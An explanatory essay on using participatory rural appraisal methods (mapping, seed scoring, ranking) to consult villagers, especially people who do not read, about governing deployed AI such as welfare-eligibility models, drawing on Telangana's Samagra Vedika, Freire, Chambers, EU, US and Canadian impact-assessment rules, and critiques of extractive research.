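# Using participatory rural appraisal to ask communities how deployed AI should be governed

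## What participatory rural appraisal is and where it came from

Participatory rural appraisal (PRA) is a family of spoken and visual methods that local people use to map, rank, score and discuss their own situation. Outsiders convene the meeting and offer the methods, and local people supply the content. Development workers developed PRA in Kenyan and Indian villages in the late 1980s and have since used it for questions about land, water, crops, health and poverty. Most of its tools don't require reading. For example, villagers draw a map on the ground with a stick, or place seeds in a grid to show how well each kind of tree serves them for fuel, shade or fodder.

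AI systems now advise farmers, assist health workers and check welfare lists in places where many people do not read. Someone has to decide who checks each system's output, which records it may use, who hears appeals and when to switch it off. Agencies could use PRA to put these decisions to the people whose food, work or treatment depends on them. But people with little schooling may not know enough about an AI system to judge it, and the exercise may benefit the agency running it more than the people who take part.

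### A ration list and a model

In an invented example, a district food office keeps a list of 200 households in one village that receive subsidised grain. To find families that no longer qualify, the office runs a model over government records of land, vehicles, electricity bills and jobs, and the model flags 20 households for removal. Of those 20, 8 are entitled to the grain, including the household of a widow whose late husband had nearly the same name as a man who owns a tractor. The model misses 6 other households that are not entitled, and they keep drawing their ration.

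From the same results, the food office could truthfully report that the model classed 186 of the 200 households correctly, or 93 percent, and the widow's neighbours could truthfully reply that 8 of the 20 families about to lose their grain should keep it. A villager who cannot read the list may still have a good deal to say about how many wrongly removed families the village should accept for each undeserving one caught, and about what the office must do before it stops anyone's grain.

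The tractor example is made up, but this kind of error is real. In the southern Indian state of Telangana, officials check claims for food, pensions and housing against Samagra Vedika, a system that merges records from many government databases into a profile of each resident. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software scores how likely two records are to describe the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains how the system uses this technique, called entity resolution.

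Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her family's ration because of a wrong match. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), the software matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Families with a car do not qualify. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they accepted its result, and nobody visited the house. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, Bee traced the car's real owner. The officials then admitted the error but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which was also untrue.

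It is harder to say how common such cases are. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of the deleted cards, and the state received 491,899 applications. By July it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. These figures don't distinguish the software's mistakes from those of officials, and they leave out families that never applied. They do show that thousands of families lost food they had a right to. The state's information technology secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, defended the system by arguing that in-person verification had been opaque and corrupt. His defence has some weight, because village officers checking by hand were not reliably fair either.

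Samagra Vedika still appears to be in use. In May 2026 Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a "Unified Card" for every citizen, backed by an AI-based profiling system. One aim was to "eliminate human interface", according to Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026). South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026) reported that two months later ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Reddy to disclose how Samagra Vedika works and to stop using it until a law governs it. They would have little reason to ask him to stop if the system were no longer running.

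Amnesty International lists schemes similar to Telangana's in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. In September 2026 the engineering institute IIT-Kanpur presented a "Family Score" that uses existing government data to identify needy households. It had demonstrated the score with the government of Andhra Pradesh, and Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) describes it as a faster and cheaper alternative to surveys. The founders of PRA were also dissatisfied with surveys, but they responded by asking villagers in a different way.

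### Education as deposit, education as dialogue

PRA acquired its belief that poor people can analyse their own circumstances largely through Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught adults to read. His *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, first published in 1968, draws on that teaching and on what he observed during six years of political exile. The book is openly a theory of domination as well as a theory of education.

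In the book's second chapter, Freire argues that most teaching works like banking, with the teacher making deposits and the students storing them. A pupil learns to recite that the capital of Pará is Belém without understanding what a capital is, or what Belém means for Pará and Pará for Brazil. The teacher picks the content without consulting the students, who adapt to it. Freire argues that the more effort people put into storing deposits, the less they develop the critical awareness they might use to change their situation, and that this suits people who benefit from things as they are. He makes the same criticism of paternalistic welfare, which treats the poor as individual cases, deviants from a healthy society who need correcting. Bee's dispute treated her problem as an individual case too. She had to prove, alone, that one record was wrong, and nobody discussed the rule that let a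 name match outweigh a visit to her house.

Freire contrasts banking with "problem-posing" education, in which teacher and students examine some part of the students' own world together and learn from each other. The teacher still brings material, but presents it for the students to consider and revises her own view as they express theirs. Freire describes a group in Chile that was using a picture to discuss the idea of culture. A peasant whom a banking teacher would have called completely ignorant said, "Now I see that without man there is no world." The teacher answered with a counter-argument, as one would to a colleague.

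Freire called what such discussion should produce *conscientização*, or conscientization in English. The book's translator defines it as learning to perceive social, political and economic contradictions and to act against the oppressive elements of reality. Some participants in Freire's training courses feared that poor people who came to see an injustice clearly would become fanatics or fall apart. A former factory worker on one course replied that he had started out naive and become critical when he discovered how naive he was, but had neither become a fanatic nor fallen apart.

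Freire's theory supports the claim that villagers need no schooling to judge a ration model. It also creates a difficulty for whoever explains the model to them first. Someone must, because villagers cannot find out by talking among themselves that software compared two spellings of a name. Freire's account allows such an explanation if it opens a discussion in which the villagers can contradict the explainer, and does not end with a test of whether they have memorised it.

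Freire's admirers have not always faced a further difficulty with his approach. A teacher who is already convinced that the students are oppressed has also decided what they ought to discover. If the villagers discuss the model and decide that they prefer it to the old village officer, a strict Freirean might conclude that their consciousness needs more work. Robert Chambers, a development researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton and the main chronicler of PRA, saw this danger. He found that positions in the research tradition Freire inspired ranged "from radical crypto-paternalism to open-ended facilitation", and PRA, at least in principle, belongs with the latter.

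### What PRA took from Freire, and from others

*The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (Chambers, 1994) lists five sources of PRA: activist participatory research, agroecosystem analysis, applied anthropology, field research on farming systems, and rapid rural appraisal (RRA). Freire's influence came through activist participatory research, in which researchers use dialogue to raise poor people's awareness and confidence and to support their action. In Bangladesh, for instance, poor villagers helped investigate the power structure of 10 villages and how the local elite intercepted government benefits meant for the poor.

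The contribution of this tradition, Chambers says, lay more in concepts than in methods. He names three shared ideas:

- Poor people have the creativity and the ability to investigate their own circumstances, analyse them and make plans, and much of that work should be theirs.
- Outsiders have a role as conveners, catalysts and facilitators.
- The weak and marginalised can and should gain power.

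All three are prescriptions for how outsiders should behave, and they leave open what to do in a meeting with villagers. For practical methods, PRA drew heavily on agroecosystem analysis, which the ecologist Gordon Conway and colleagues at the University of Chiang Mai in Thailand developed from 1978. Its users studied a farming area through sketch maps, systematic walks, seasonal calendars and diagrams, and they scored and ranked possible actions. Many of the tools a facilitator would use to discuss the ration model therefore began as ways for scientists to study farms.

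Applied anthropologists brought to participatory rural appraisal patience, an insistence on good rapport, and the distinction between an outsider's categories and those of the people being studied. Farming systems researchers had found that fields that looked untidy often made good sense, and that small farmers ran their own experiments.

RRA, the fifth source, was PRA's direct forerunner. It emerged in the late 1970s among professionals who distrusted the two usual ways of learning about villages. One was the quick visit from the city, which Chambers calls rural development tourism. Visitors kept to the roadsides, came in the dry season, and met men more than women and the better-off more than the poor. The other was the long questionnaire survey, which was often inaccurate and took so long to process that the report arrived late. The report also went unread. RRA teams used semi-structured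 interviews, direct observation and existing records to find out what they needed in days or weeks. They respected what villagers knew, but they took the information away and analysed it elsewhere.

### From RRA to PRA, 1988

The word "participatory" entered RRA's vocabulary in 1985, when delegates at a conference at the University of Khon Kaen in Thailand listed "participatory RRA" as one of seven types. Practice changed in 1988, in two places at about the same time. In Kenya, the National Environment Secretariat and Clark University carried out an RRA in Mbusanyi, a community in Machakos District. It led to a Village Resource Management Plan, adopted that September, and people later described the exercise as a participatory rural appraisal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the Aga Khan Rural Support Programme, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), wanted to make RRA more participatory and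 asked the International Institute for Environment and Development in London for help. Jennifer McCracken spent four weeks there in September and October, and villagers and programme staff conducted appraisals together in two villages.

Indian NGOs then quickly took up the approach, followed by some government bodies, including the rural development agencies of Andhra Pradesh. By early 1994, activities under the PRA label had reached at least 40 countries of the global South. Chambers admits that few studies of PRA's impact existed and that negative experiences were likely to go unnoticed. The most systematic study he could cite, from Kenya in 1993, compared six areas of a soil conservation programme. Results were best where the work had begun with a PRA and worst in a showcase area where officials had not involved the farmers. However, six areas is a small sample, and programmes willing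 to begin with a PRA may also have other strengths.

Chambers's comparison of the two approaches runs roughly as follows.

| | RRA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | Late 1970s and 1980s | Late 1980s and 1990s |
| Where the innovators worked | Universities | NGOs |
| Main users at first | Aid agencies, universities | NGOs, government field organisations |
| What others had undervalued | Local people's knowledge | Local people's ability to analyse |
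| Main innovations | Methods, team management | Outsiders' behaviour, training by experience |
| Usual mode | Outsiders elicit or extract | Outsiders facilitate, local people participate |
| Ideal objective | Outsiders learn | Local people gain power |
| Longer-term outcome | Plans, projects, publications | Lasting local action and institutions |

The line on knowledge and analysis matters most for AI. A food office using RRA would ask villagers which of the 20 flags are wrong. They could probably say, and the office would have a more accurate list. An office using PRA would also ask them whether a flag should ever stop a family's grain before somebody has visited, and would let them work out their reasons among themselves.

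In practice the two approaches differ by degree. Chambers describes a continuum from extractive through elicitive and sharing to empowering. Along it, the outsider's role changes from investigator to facilitator, and ownership of the information passes from outsiders to local people. Both approaches now use most of the same tools, so the tools do not determine where an exercise falls. If a consultant has villagers score four appeal procedures with seeds, photographs the result and writes it up in the state capital, the exercise is near the extractive end, even if they enjoy it. It is near the empowering end if the villagers choose what to compare, keep the record and take it to the food office themselves. Chambers warned in 1994 that, as PRA became fashionable, people would relabel extractive work as PRA. This is also why he emphasizes how facilitators behave. They should "hand over the stick",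 meaning the pointer or pen and the authority that goes with it, and then resist the urge to interrupt.

### The tools, and why they suit people who do not read

Practitioners choose from a long menu and often improvise. These are the main tools:

- In participatory mapping, villagers draw their houses, fields and wells on the ground or on paper, or build a model of them.
- On a transect walk, local people lead outsiders across the area and discuss what they pass.
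- A time line sets out the events that people remember, with approximate dates.
- A seasonal calendar shows how rain, work, food, sickness or debt rises and falls over the year.
- A Venn diagram, or "chapati" diagram after the round Indian flatbread, shows which people and institutions matter to a community and how they relate.
- A linkage diagram traces causes and flows, such as what follows when a family's grain stops.
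- In wealth ranking, people sort the households they know into piles by wealth or well-being, using their own criteria.
- In matrix scoring, they place seeds or stones in a grid to show how well each option does on each of their criteria.
- In pairwise ranking, they compare options two at a time and give a reason for each choice.
- In a presentation, local people show their maps and findings to a larger group, which checks and corrects them.

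The tools work better in sequence. A village map provides a list of households, which participants then rank by wealth. The ranking helps form separate discussion groups, whose members score the options that concern them.

Using seeds and stones lets a group check information as people give it. In a survey, the interviewer writes down one person's answer and takes the form away. Nobody else in the village hears the answer, and the respondent may be unable to read what the interviewer wrote. A companion article, *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (Chambers, 1994), describes how everyone present can see the objects in a grid on the ground, point at them, argue about them and move them, so that people correct one another as they go. A woman who thinks that five seeds are too many for "complain to the ration shop owner" can take three away, and the others will ask her why. Villagers also handle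 earth and seeds with confidence, whereas they associate paper and pens with officials, and they can correct a mistake with a sweep of the hand.

People can also use seeds to compare amounts without measuring them. Few families will tell a stranger their income, especially if the stranger's employer decides who gets grain. A question about which months money is shortest is easier to answer and less threatening.

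Chambers maintains that the ability to read diagrams does not depend on literacy and appears to be nearly universal. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Tanzania in 1992, a young Maasai man who could not read, and whose literate colleagues mocked him as incapable, drew a detailed map of a large village area. In Gujarat the same year, a woman named Raiben, who also could not read, came from a neighbouring village and guided local women through a full census on cards, which they completed and checked in about four hours. These cases show that some people without schooling can do such work well. But the accounts come largely from practitioners who believed in the method, and Chambers himself warns against recording only the successes.

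One case is closely relevant to the ration list. In August 1993, about 20 people in San Mauricio, a village of just over 60 households on the Philippine island of Samar, set out to map every household, with its members, land and schooling. The village captain and secretary told them not to bother, since they already had the figures from their own census. As the map grew, the two officials noticed discrepancies and began to correct their records. By the end they had taken all their census data from the villagers' map.

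## How people are consulted about AI now, and who is missed

A French, American or Canadian agency would have to follow rules on assessing the ration model before using it. It would probably not have to ask the 200 households what they thought. None of these rules binds a food office in India, but they show what governments with detailed AI rules now expect of public agencies.

### What the law requires

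Article 27 of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) obliges public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. Systems that decide who qualifies for welfare benefits count as high-risk. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. A food office would therefore have to record that widows whose husbands had common names might lose their grain, but it would not have to consult them. A recital, which is explanatory text without binding force, adds only that organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups.

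No deployer has to do even this yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A European Parliament summary gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. However, deployers may now cross-refer to the data protection assessment they already carry out, and EDRi worries that this will lead them to look only at data protection. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, also reads the amendment as giving deployers more latitude on Article 27.

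The shortcut might accidentally lead to more consultation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that carries out a data protection assessment must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. This is closer to a duty to consult than anything in Article 27 of the AI Act, although the organisation itself judges what is appropriate.

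In the United States, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. It still applied that December, when OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advised agencies to check free open-source language models against it. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it detects fraud in government services or determines whether somebody stays eligible for a benefit, so a federal version of the ration model would almost certainly qualify.

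An agency with a high-impact system must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and, "when appropriate", offer human review and an appeal. It must also let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate", and must use that feedback to inform its decisions. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system. It can meet the feedback requirement by giving people somewhere to send comments. OMB recommends methods that include comment forms, customer surveys, requests for comment in the government's official journal, and public meetings, but the agency chooses which to use. Only some of these would reach a person who cannot read. Small pilots are exempt from the requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive one that would seriously impede critical operations, provided the agency publishes a summary of the waiver and the reason for it.

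Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision about its clients, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels of impact. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the department must state whether it will consult the clients the system will affect most, and whether it will consult clients or communities that the system will harm. It may answer "no" or "unsure" to either, as long as it explains why. It must publish the final results.

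Officials lose little by answering "no" to the questions about consultation in the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department earns points for measures that reduce risk, and if it reaches 80 percent of the maximum, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The tool offers 77 points, of which consultation of every kind accounts for 10. A department therefore needs 62 points for the deduction and can earn 67 without consulting anybody.

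The Canadian government's rules around the questionnaire require departments to involve lawyers and experts, but not clients. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, have qualified experts review the system. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends including people from impacted groups in consultations on the review "where possible". The reviewers themselves normally need five years of relevant work experience, and experience as a client does not count.

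The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reports that one theme in the feedback was that the government should create opportunities for the public to take part in decisions on AI policy. The Secretariat's response included adding Indigenous groups to the list of people a department might consult. A longer list may remind officials of someone they had forgotten, but they can still select none of the groups on it.

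### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to be consulted, at least on paper. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, a state must consult in good faith with the peoples concerned before it adopts laws or administrative measures that may affect them. It must do so through representative institutions they have chosen, with the aim of obtaining their free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the state has decided, and "informed" means that people know what they are agreeing to.

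All three words would be useful to anyone consulting a village about a ration model. In particular, asking for consent implies that people might refuse, whereas asking for feedback usually implies that the system will go ahead. But governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about whether refusal amounts to a veto. The declaration is also not binding in itself, and it was written before welfare offices used AI, so a community would first have to argue that a new model is an administrative measure that affects it. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which requires consultation with the aim of reaching agreement or consent, binds the states that have ratified it, but India is not one of them.

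### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have also held consultations, mostly about how chatbots should behave. One of the first was Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals in English on a website. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude.

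In 2025 OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank alternative answers to the same request. It then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages as a result, and postponed or rejected other changes.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States into small online discussion groups. A second forum in 2024 included people from India and Nigeria. Participants answered the same questions before and after the discussions, so Stanford could report how their opinions had shifted. It is harder to trace a particular change in a Meta product to what participants said.

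The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, in which roughly 1,000 people at a time, from dozens of countries, answer questions online about AI in general. It publishes the answers, and companies and governments are free to use or ignore them.

| Exercise | Could a person who cannot read take part? | Was it about a named system in use? | Could participants refuse the system? | Who held the decision? |
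|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Not without help | No, an experimental model | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Not without help | Yes, the rules for OpenAI's models | No | OpenAI |
| Meta and Stanford's forums | In part, since people talked to each other | No, chatbots and AI agents in general | No | Meta |
| Global Dialogues | Not without help | No | No | Whoever reads the results |

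Refusal matters less for a chatbot than for the ration model, because people who dislike a chatbot can usually stop using it, but a household cannot opt out of the model without giving up its grain. The need to read is a more serious barrier, but organisers of deliberative polls have shown that it can be overcome in places where few people read.

These exercises would miss a village even if everybody could read, because the organisers wanted the views of the general public. If the village on the ration list has 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 Indians has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. Such a sample can show what people across a country think about AI and welfare, but not what the 20 families about to lose their grain would accept.

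### Commons Connect

No one seems to have published a case of using PRA's ranking and scoring to set rules for an AI system already in use. The nearest case appears to be Commons Connect, an app that helps Indian villages plan wells, farm ponds and small dams. *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026), a University of Manchester study, describes the app's process as modelled on PRA.

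The CommonsTech Foundation, a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, makes the app, and local charities have tested it in villages. Its main users are "landscape stewards", who are mostly young people or other residents with some experience of dealing with the council. The process runs as follows:

1. Data scientists at the foundation use machine learning on satellite and environmental data to locate wells and ponds and to detect changes in rainfall, crops and tree cover.
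2. Stewards take the resulting map from settlement to settlement. Residents add what a satellite cannot detect, such as whether a well needs repair, who owns it and which households can draw from it. Stewards also record households' caste, livelihood and income.
3. With the combined map in front of them, residents and stewards discuss what the village needs and agree on proposals.
4. The stewards enter the proposals into the app, which generates a Detailed Project Report.
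5. The report goes to the village council and then to the panchayat, the elected local government for a group of villages, which decides what to approve. At the time of the study, most of the money came from India's rural employment guarantee scheme.

The designers started from problems they had noticed in the funding scheme rather than from software. Funds reached villages very unevenly, some village meetings never took place, and powerful residents often steered the others to their own benefit (elite capture). The designers wanted communities to have a digital record of their requests that they could later compare with what the council built.

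Ganapathy and colleagues studied how this worked in practice by observing two pilots in April 2025 and holding seven group discussions that November, along with 11 interviews. They spoke to 58 people: 7 from the foundation, 8 from the charities, 18 stewards and 25 other community members.

Several stewards described the map as a way to start an argument about fairness. The satellite data show how many wells there are, but not who may use them. One steward gave the example of a count in which the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, among India's most disadvantaged groups, had 2 wells while another group of castes had 10, and then asked how to make it equal. In Rajasthan, a villager pointed out that people with little land depend on shared wells, and that the app could now show how many of these people each well served.

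The meetings mattered at least as much as the map. People from lower castes often live at the edge of a village, in one case 2.5 kilometres from the centre, and many did not come to the council's meetings. The Commons Connect teams went to each settlement instead, which is ordinary PRA practice and needs no AI. Ganapathy and colleagues suggest that the AI's role may have been modest, and that most of the benefit came from training people and changing who took part.

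One charity worker said that his team also told trainees not to believe tools like the app and to go and check for themselves. A steward estimated that the app's data differed from conditions on the ground by 10 to 20 percent, and said that when the two didn't match they followed the villagers, who "know their village much better". Another charity worker argued that a technical problem flagged in the app was not a valid reason to reject what a village had asked for. By contrast, officials in Telangana trusted the software in Bismillah Bee's case.

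According to a charity worker, the stewards could easily follow a fall in rainfall during their training when it was given as a row of numbers (1,600, 1,400, 1,200, 1,000), but they did not understand the same kind of information as a graph. Chambers's confidence that nearly everyone can read diagrams applied to diagrams that people make themselves, about places they know. A graph depends on conventions that somebody has to teach, so a facilitator should not assume that a picture of a model's error rate will be clearer than a spoken number.

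The study also found weaknesses in the tool. The app worked in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Kannada, but in November 2025 it still produced the Detailed Project Report only in English, so most residents could not have read the request it made on their behalf. The stewards depended on staff to interpret the data, and other villagers could not realistically use the app. Ganapathy and colleagues warn that communities could end up mainly supplying data, with little ability to act on it.

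The study's positive findings need some caution because community members other than stewards took part in only three of the seven group discussions, and charity staff were present at all seven. The charities also arranged the visits and, in Odisha, translated. A villager who thought the app was a waste of time would have had to say so in front of the people who had introduced it. The researchers acknowledge that the most marginalised villagers are under-represented, and that the stewards tend to be better educated and better connected than their neighbours. They did not measure whether poorer castes ended up with more wells.

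### Feeding an AI tool and governing one

Villagers who take part in Commons Connect help decide what their village should build, but they have much less say over the app. The foundation chose the indicators, the languages and the household details that stewards collect. Trusting a villager over the app is a sensible rule for governing AI, but it came from the foundation and the charities, and either could drop it.

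Using PRA to feed an AI tool therefore differs from using it to govern one, even with the same maps and seeds, because people answer different questions:

| | Questions that feed the tool | Questions that govern the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Connect | Which households use this well? Where should the next pond go? | Should the app hold a family's caste and income? May the council turn down a pond because of the app's data? |
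| Ration model | Does this family own a tractor? | Who must visit before the office stops the grain? Should the office use the model at all? |

Feeding corrections to a tool can do people a lot of good. If the villagers corrected all 8 wrong flags, 8 families would keep their grain, and those families might reasonably care more about that than about any principle of governance. But the office could run the model again the next year under the same rules, and the villagers would have to check its flags again, presumably without pay. Their corrections might also strengthen the case for keeping the model, since the office could report fewer errors without mentioning who had found them.

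Ganapathy's blog post about fieldwork on a tool that matches Commons Connect gives a serious reason not to hold a separate discussion about the AI. Ganapathy recalls that the villagers never recognised the tool as AI and did not want lessons in how the algorithm worked. They asked whether it could help them strengthen their claims, record violations of their rights and hold the village council to account. If this is typical, a facilitator who comes to discuss "AI governance" may find that villagers have little interest in the subject.

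The villagers in that account were dealing with a tool that might help them get a pond. A family whose grain ration has stopped, like Bee's, has a stronger reason to ask what the software did. Even so, it would make sense to start by discussing the grain, and bring in the ration model when someone asks why a name has disappeared from the list.

Ganapathy also proposes that people name "non-use cases", meaning jobs they want AI kept out of, and that anyone planning a system ask the people it will affect most whether they want it. The Canadian assessment form includes a similar question, but department officials answer it. They must say whether they considered a process without automation and, if so, why they preferred the automated one.

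## Deciding whether to hold the exercise at all

Nobody asked the villagers whether they wanted the ration model. Those who would have refused it might also refuse a two-day meeting about it, because they would lose working time and have to discuss how well off their neighbours are in front of the officials who control their grain. The organisers therefore need to decide whether to hold the meeting before they decide whom to invite. The main case against holding it comes from people who have studied, or grown up in, communities that outsiders research heavily.

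### The charge of extraction

Critics of extractive research argue that outsiders choose the question, take people's time and knowledge to answer it, and then own and benefit from the result, whether it is a report, a degree, a contract or better software. The people who answered, who have little, see no change, and even if the meeting was pleasant, they have given something valuable to people who have more.

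Plenty of useful research fits the first half of that description, including vaccine trials, which most people would still want to go ahead. The argument depends mainly on the claim that those who answered see no change, which may be true of some exercises but not others. The critics also disagree about why nothing changes, and therefore about how to fix it.

Chambers mostly blamed methods and manners. He thought large questionnaire surveys survived partly because they gave field investigators steady work and supplied central computers with comparable numbers. PRA was his remedy, and it also required less money and staff time. He cites a South Indian community of 412 households where a questionnaire on economic status cost 7,111 rupees and took 776 staff hours, while wealth ranking cost 1,011 rupees and took 96 hours. But those figures cover only the organisation's money and time, and leave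 out the villagers' hours, which are what critics of extraction worry about.

In *Decolonizing Methodologies*, the Māori education scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith traces the trouble to colonial rule. She recalls that Western scientists filled the skulls of Indigenous people's ancestors with millet seed to measure their capacity for thought. In her view, the policies that research helped to justify did more damage than the researchers' visits and rude questions. Indigenous people learned little that was new from the research, she writes, while it "made careers for people who already had jobs". A food office could likewise use a PRA to justify a policy, by citing one village's scores as grounds for extending the model to the whole district.

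Tuhiwai Smith does not want research to stop. She trains Māori researchers, and half her book is about research that Indigenous communities direct themselves. She reports that these communities ask a visiting researcher who owns the work, who framed its questions, who will benefit, and whether the researcher can help with practical jobs such as fixing the generator.

In *R-Words*, Tuck and Yang (2017) defend a right to refuse, writing mainly about Indigenous and other heavily studied communities in North America. They argue that researchers invite these people to speak mainly about their pain, believing that proof of harm will persuade someone powerful to repair it. The repair rarely comes, and the community is left with a story in which it is broken. Tuck and Yang add that participation does not solve this, because people can also make a spectacle of their own suffering. This directly challenges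 PRA, whose founders put great faith in letting people do their own analysis.

Tuck and Yang argue that refusal can also mean studying something else. They describe how the artist Ken Gonzales-Day removed the victim and the rope from old photographs of lynchings, so that viewers had to look at the crowd. Similarly, an organisation could decline to collect the stories of the 8 wrongly flagged families and instead examine which records the food office chose, how many errors it was prepared to accept, and who signs the removals. Tuck and Yang warn against lifting Indigenous ideas of sovereignty into other settings, so not all of their argument applies to an Indian village, but the suggestion to look harder at the powerful party does.

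Mayssoun Sukarieh and Stuart Tannock examined the effects of repeated research on Shatila, a Palestinian refugee camp in Beirut. They wrote about it in the journal *Sociology*, and Sukarieh also describes it in Al-Shabaka's *Bartering Palestine for Research*. One library in Beirut listed 240 academic articles and 128 books and manuscripts on Shatila, but only 17 articles on another camp 15 minutes away. A grocer named Rabie said that 30 researchers had given him a voice, in six languages, and that he had never heard it back.

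Researchers often told residents that taking part would help the Palestinian cause, and most residents had come to see this as a ploy. One American doctoral student arrived to study HIV, found no cases, and came back a month later to study the menopause. A local charity gathered some women, who thought the topic irrelevant but had to take part because they depended on the charity. The same could happen in any village where one organisation both hands out help and recruits participants. Writing for Al-Shabaka, Sukarieh concludes that the right response is sometimes to do no new research at all, and that moving on to a less-studied community is not enough.

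### How PRA became extractive

PRA's founders had hoped to escape the charge that participation was only cosmetic, but within a few years they were bringing it against their own followers. *Paradigm Shifts and the Practice of Participatory Research and Development* (Chambers 1994) distinguishes three uses of "participation": a cosmetic label, a way to get local people to contribute labour to an outsider's project, and a process through which they take command of their own. The relabelling Chambers warned of had already begun. Another of his articles from that year mentions an urban environmental survey whose writer introduced a questionnaire as being in the spirit of PRA.

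Even Chambers did not always notice extraction when the method worked well. To show that PRA could outdo questionnaires, he quotes Selina Adjebeng-Asem, a Nigerian academic who had trained 16 researchers to monitor a soybean project. The researchers had gathered "an incredible amount of information within an hour and a half visit". In the quoted passage, she is delighted with what they learned but does not mention what the villagers did with it.

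Demand from donors made matters worse. Cornwall and Pratt's *The use and abuse of participatory rural appraisal* draws on research with practitioners in Kenya, Mexico and Nepal. It repeats stories of consultants who finished a "PRA" in one afternoon by gathering whoever was around, dividing them into groups and having each group fill in a diagram. In other stories, villagers met the visiting team with copies of the diagrams they had drawn for the previous team, and one village built a weatherproof map for such visits.

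Cornwall and Pratt admit that these tales may be apocryphal. Practitioners' complaints about their own profession are better evidence. A Nepali practitioner described people who applied some tools and left, and nothing happened afterwards. A Kenyan trainer called PRA "a kind of password" for getting funds. Chambers himself complained in 1997 of "abuse and malpractice on a massive scale". But nobody seems to have counted the bad exercises, and practitioners disagreed about what made an exercise bad. Some objected that PRA was too rushed, and others that it took too much of people's time.

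When a donor treats PRA as a formality, a consultant who asks for more time, or for a real decision to discuss, may lose the contract to a competitor who asks for neither. This incentive is easier to establish than how widespread the problem is. Later codes of conduct and checklists for donors did not change who paid the consultant.

### What AI adds

Critics of AI call hollow participation "participation-washing". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) explains that this includes passing something off as participation, doing participation badly, and using participants' voices to support aims that somebody has already set. The paper gives a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when British officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' participation to make British rule look legitimate. It also quotes the American writer Sherry Arnstein, who argued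 in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

Making consultation compulsory would not necessarily help. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that where cities require participation workshops before they approve a building project, the experts can hold the workshop and ignore what people say. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on AI in the public sector, argues that officials who must prove they consulted people will favour contributions that fit easily into a report, such as preferences and themes, over a refusal to discuss the system or a demand not to use it.

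AI also gives organisers something new to take from a community, which is training data. Sloane and colleagues note that people already improve models without pay and often without knowing it, for instance when they sort photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In a PRA on the ration model, villagers who explained which flags were wrong would produce training data, because each answer pairs a family's records with the correct result. One village's twenty examples would hardly improve a model, but 500 such villages would supply 10,000, and the company that made the software could sell the improved version to other states.

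The discussion might also stray to the 6 households that the model missed, and those families could then lose their grain because of a meeting meant to give the village a say. Some of their neighbours might think that fair, but they should know beforehand that an official will be listening. Birhane and colleagues write that participating "requires knowing that one is participating".

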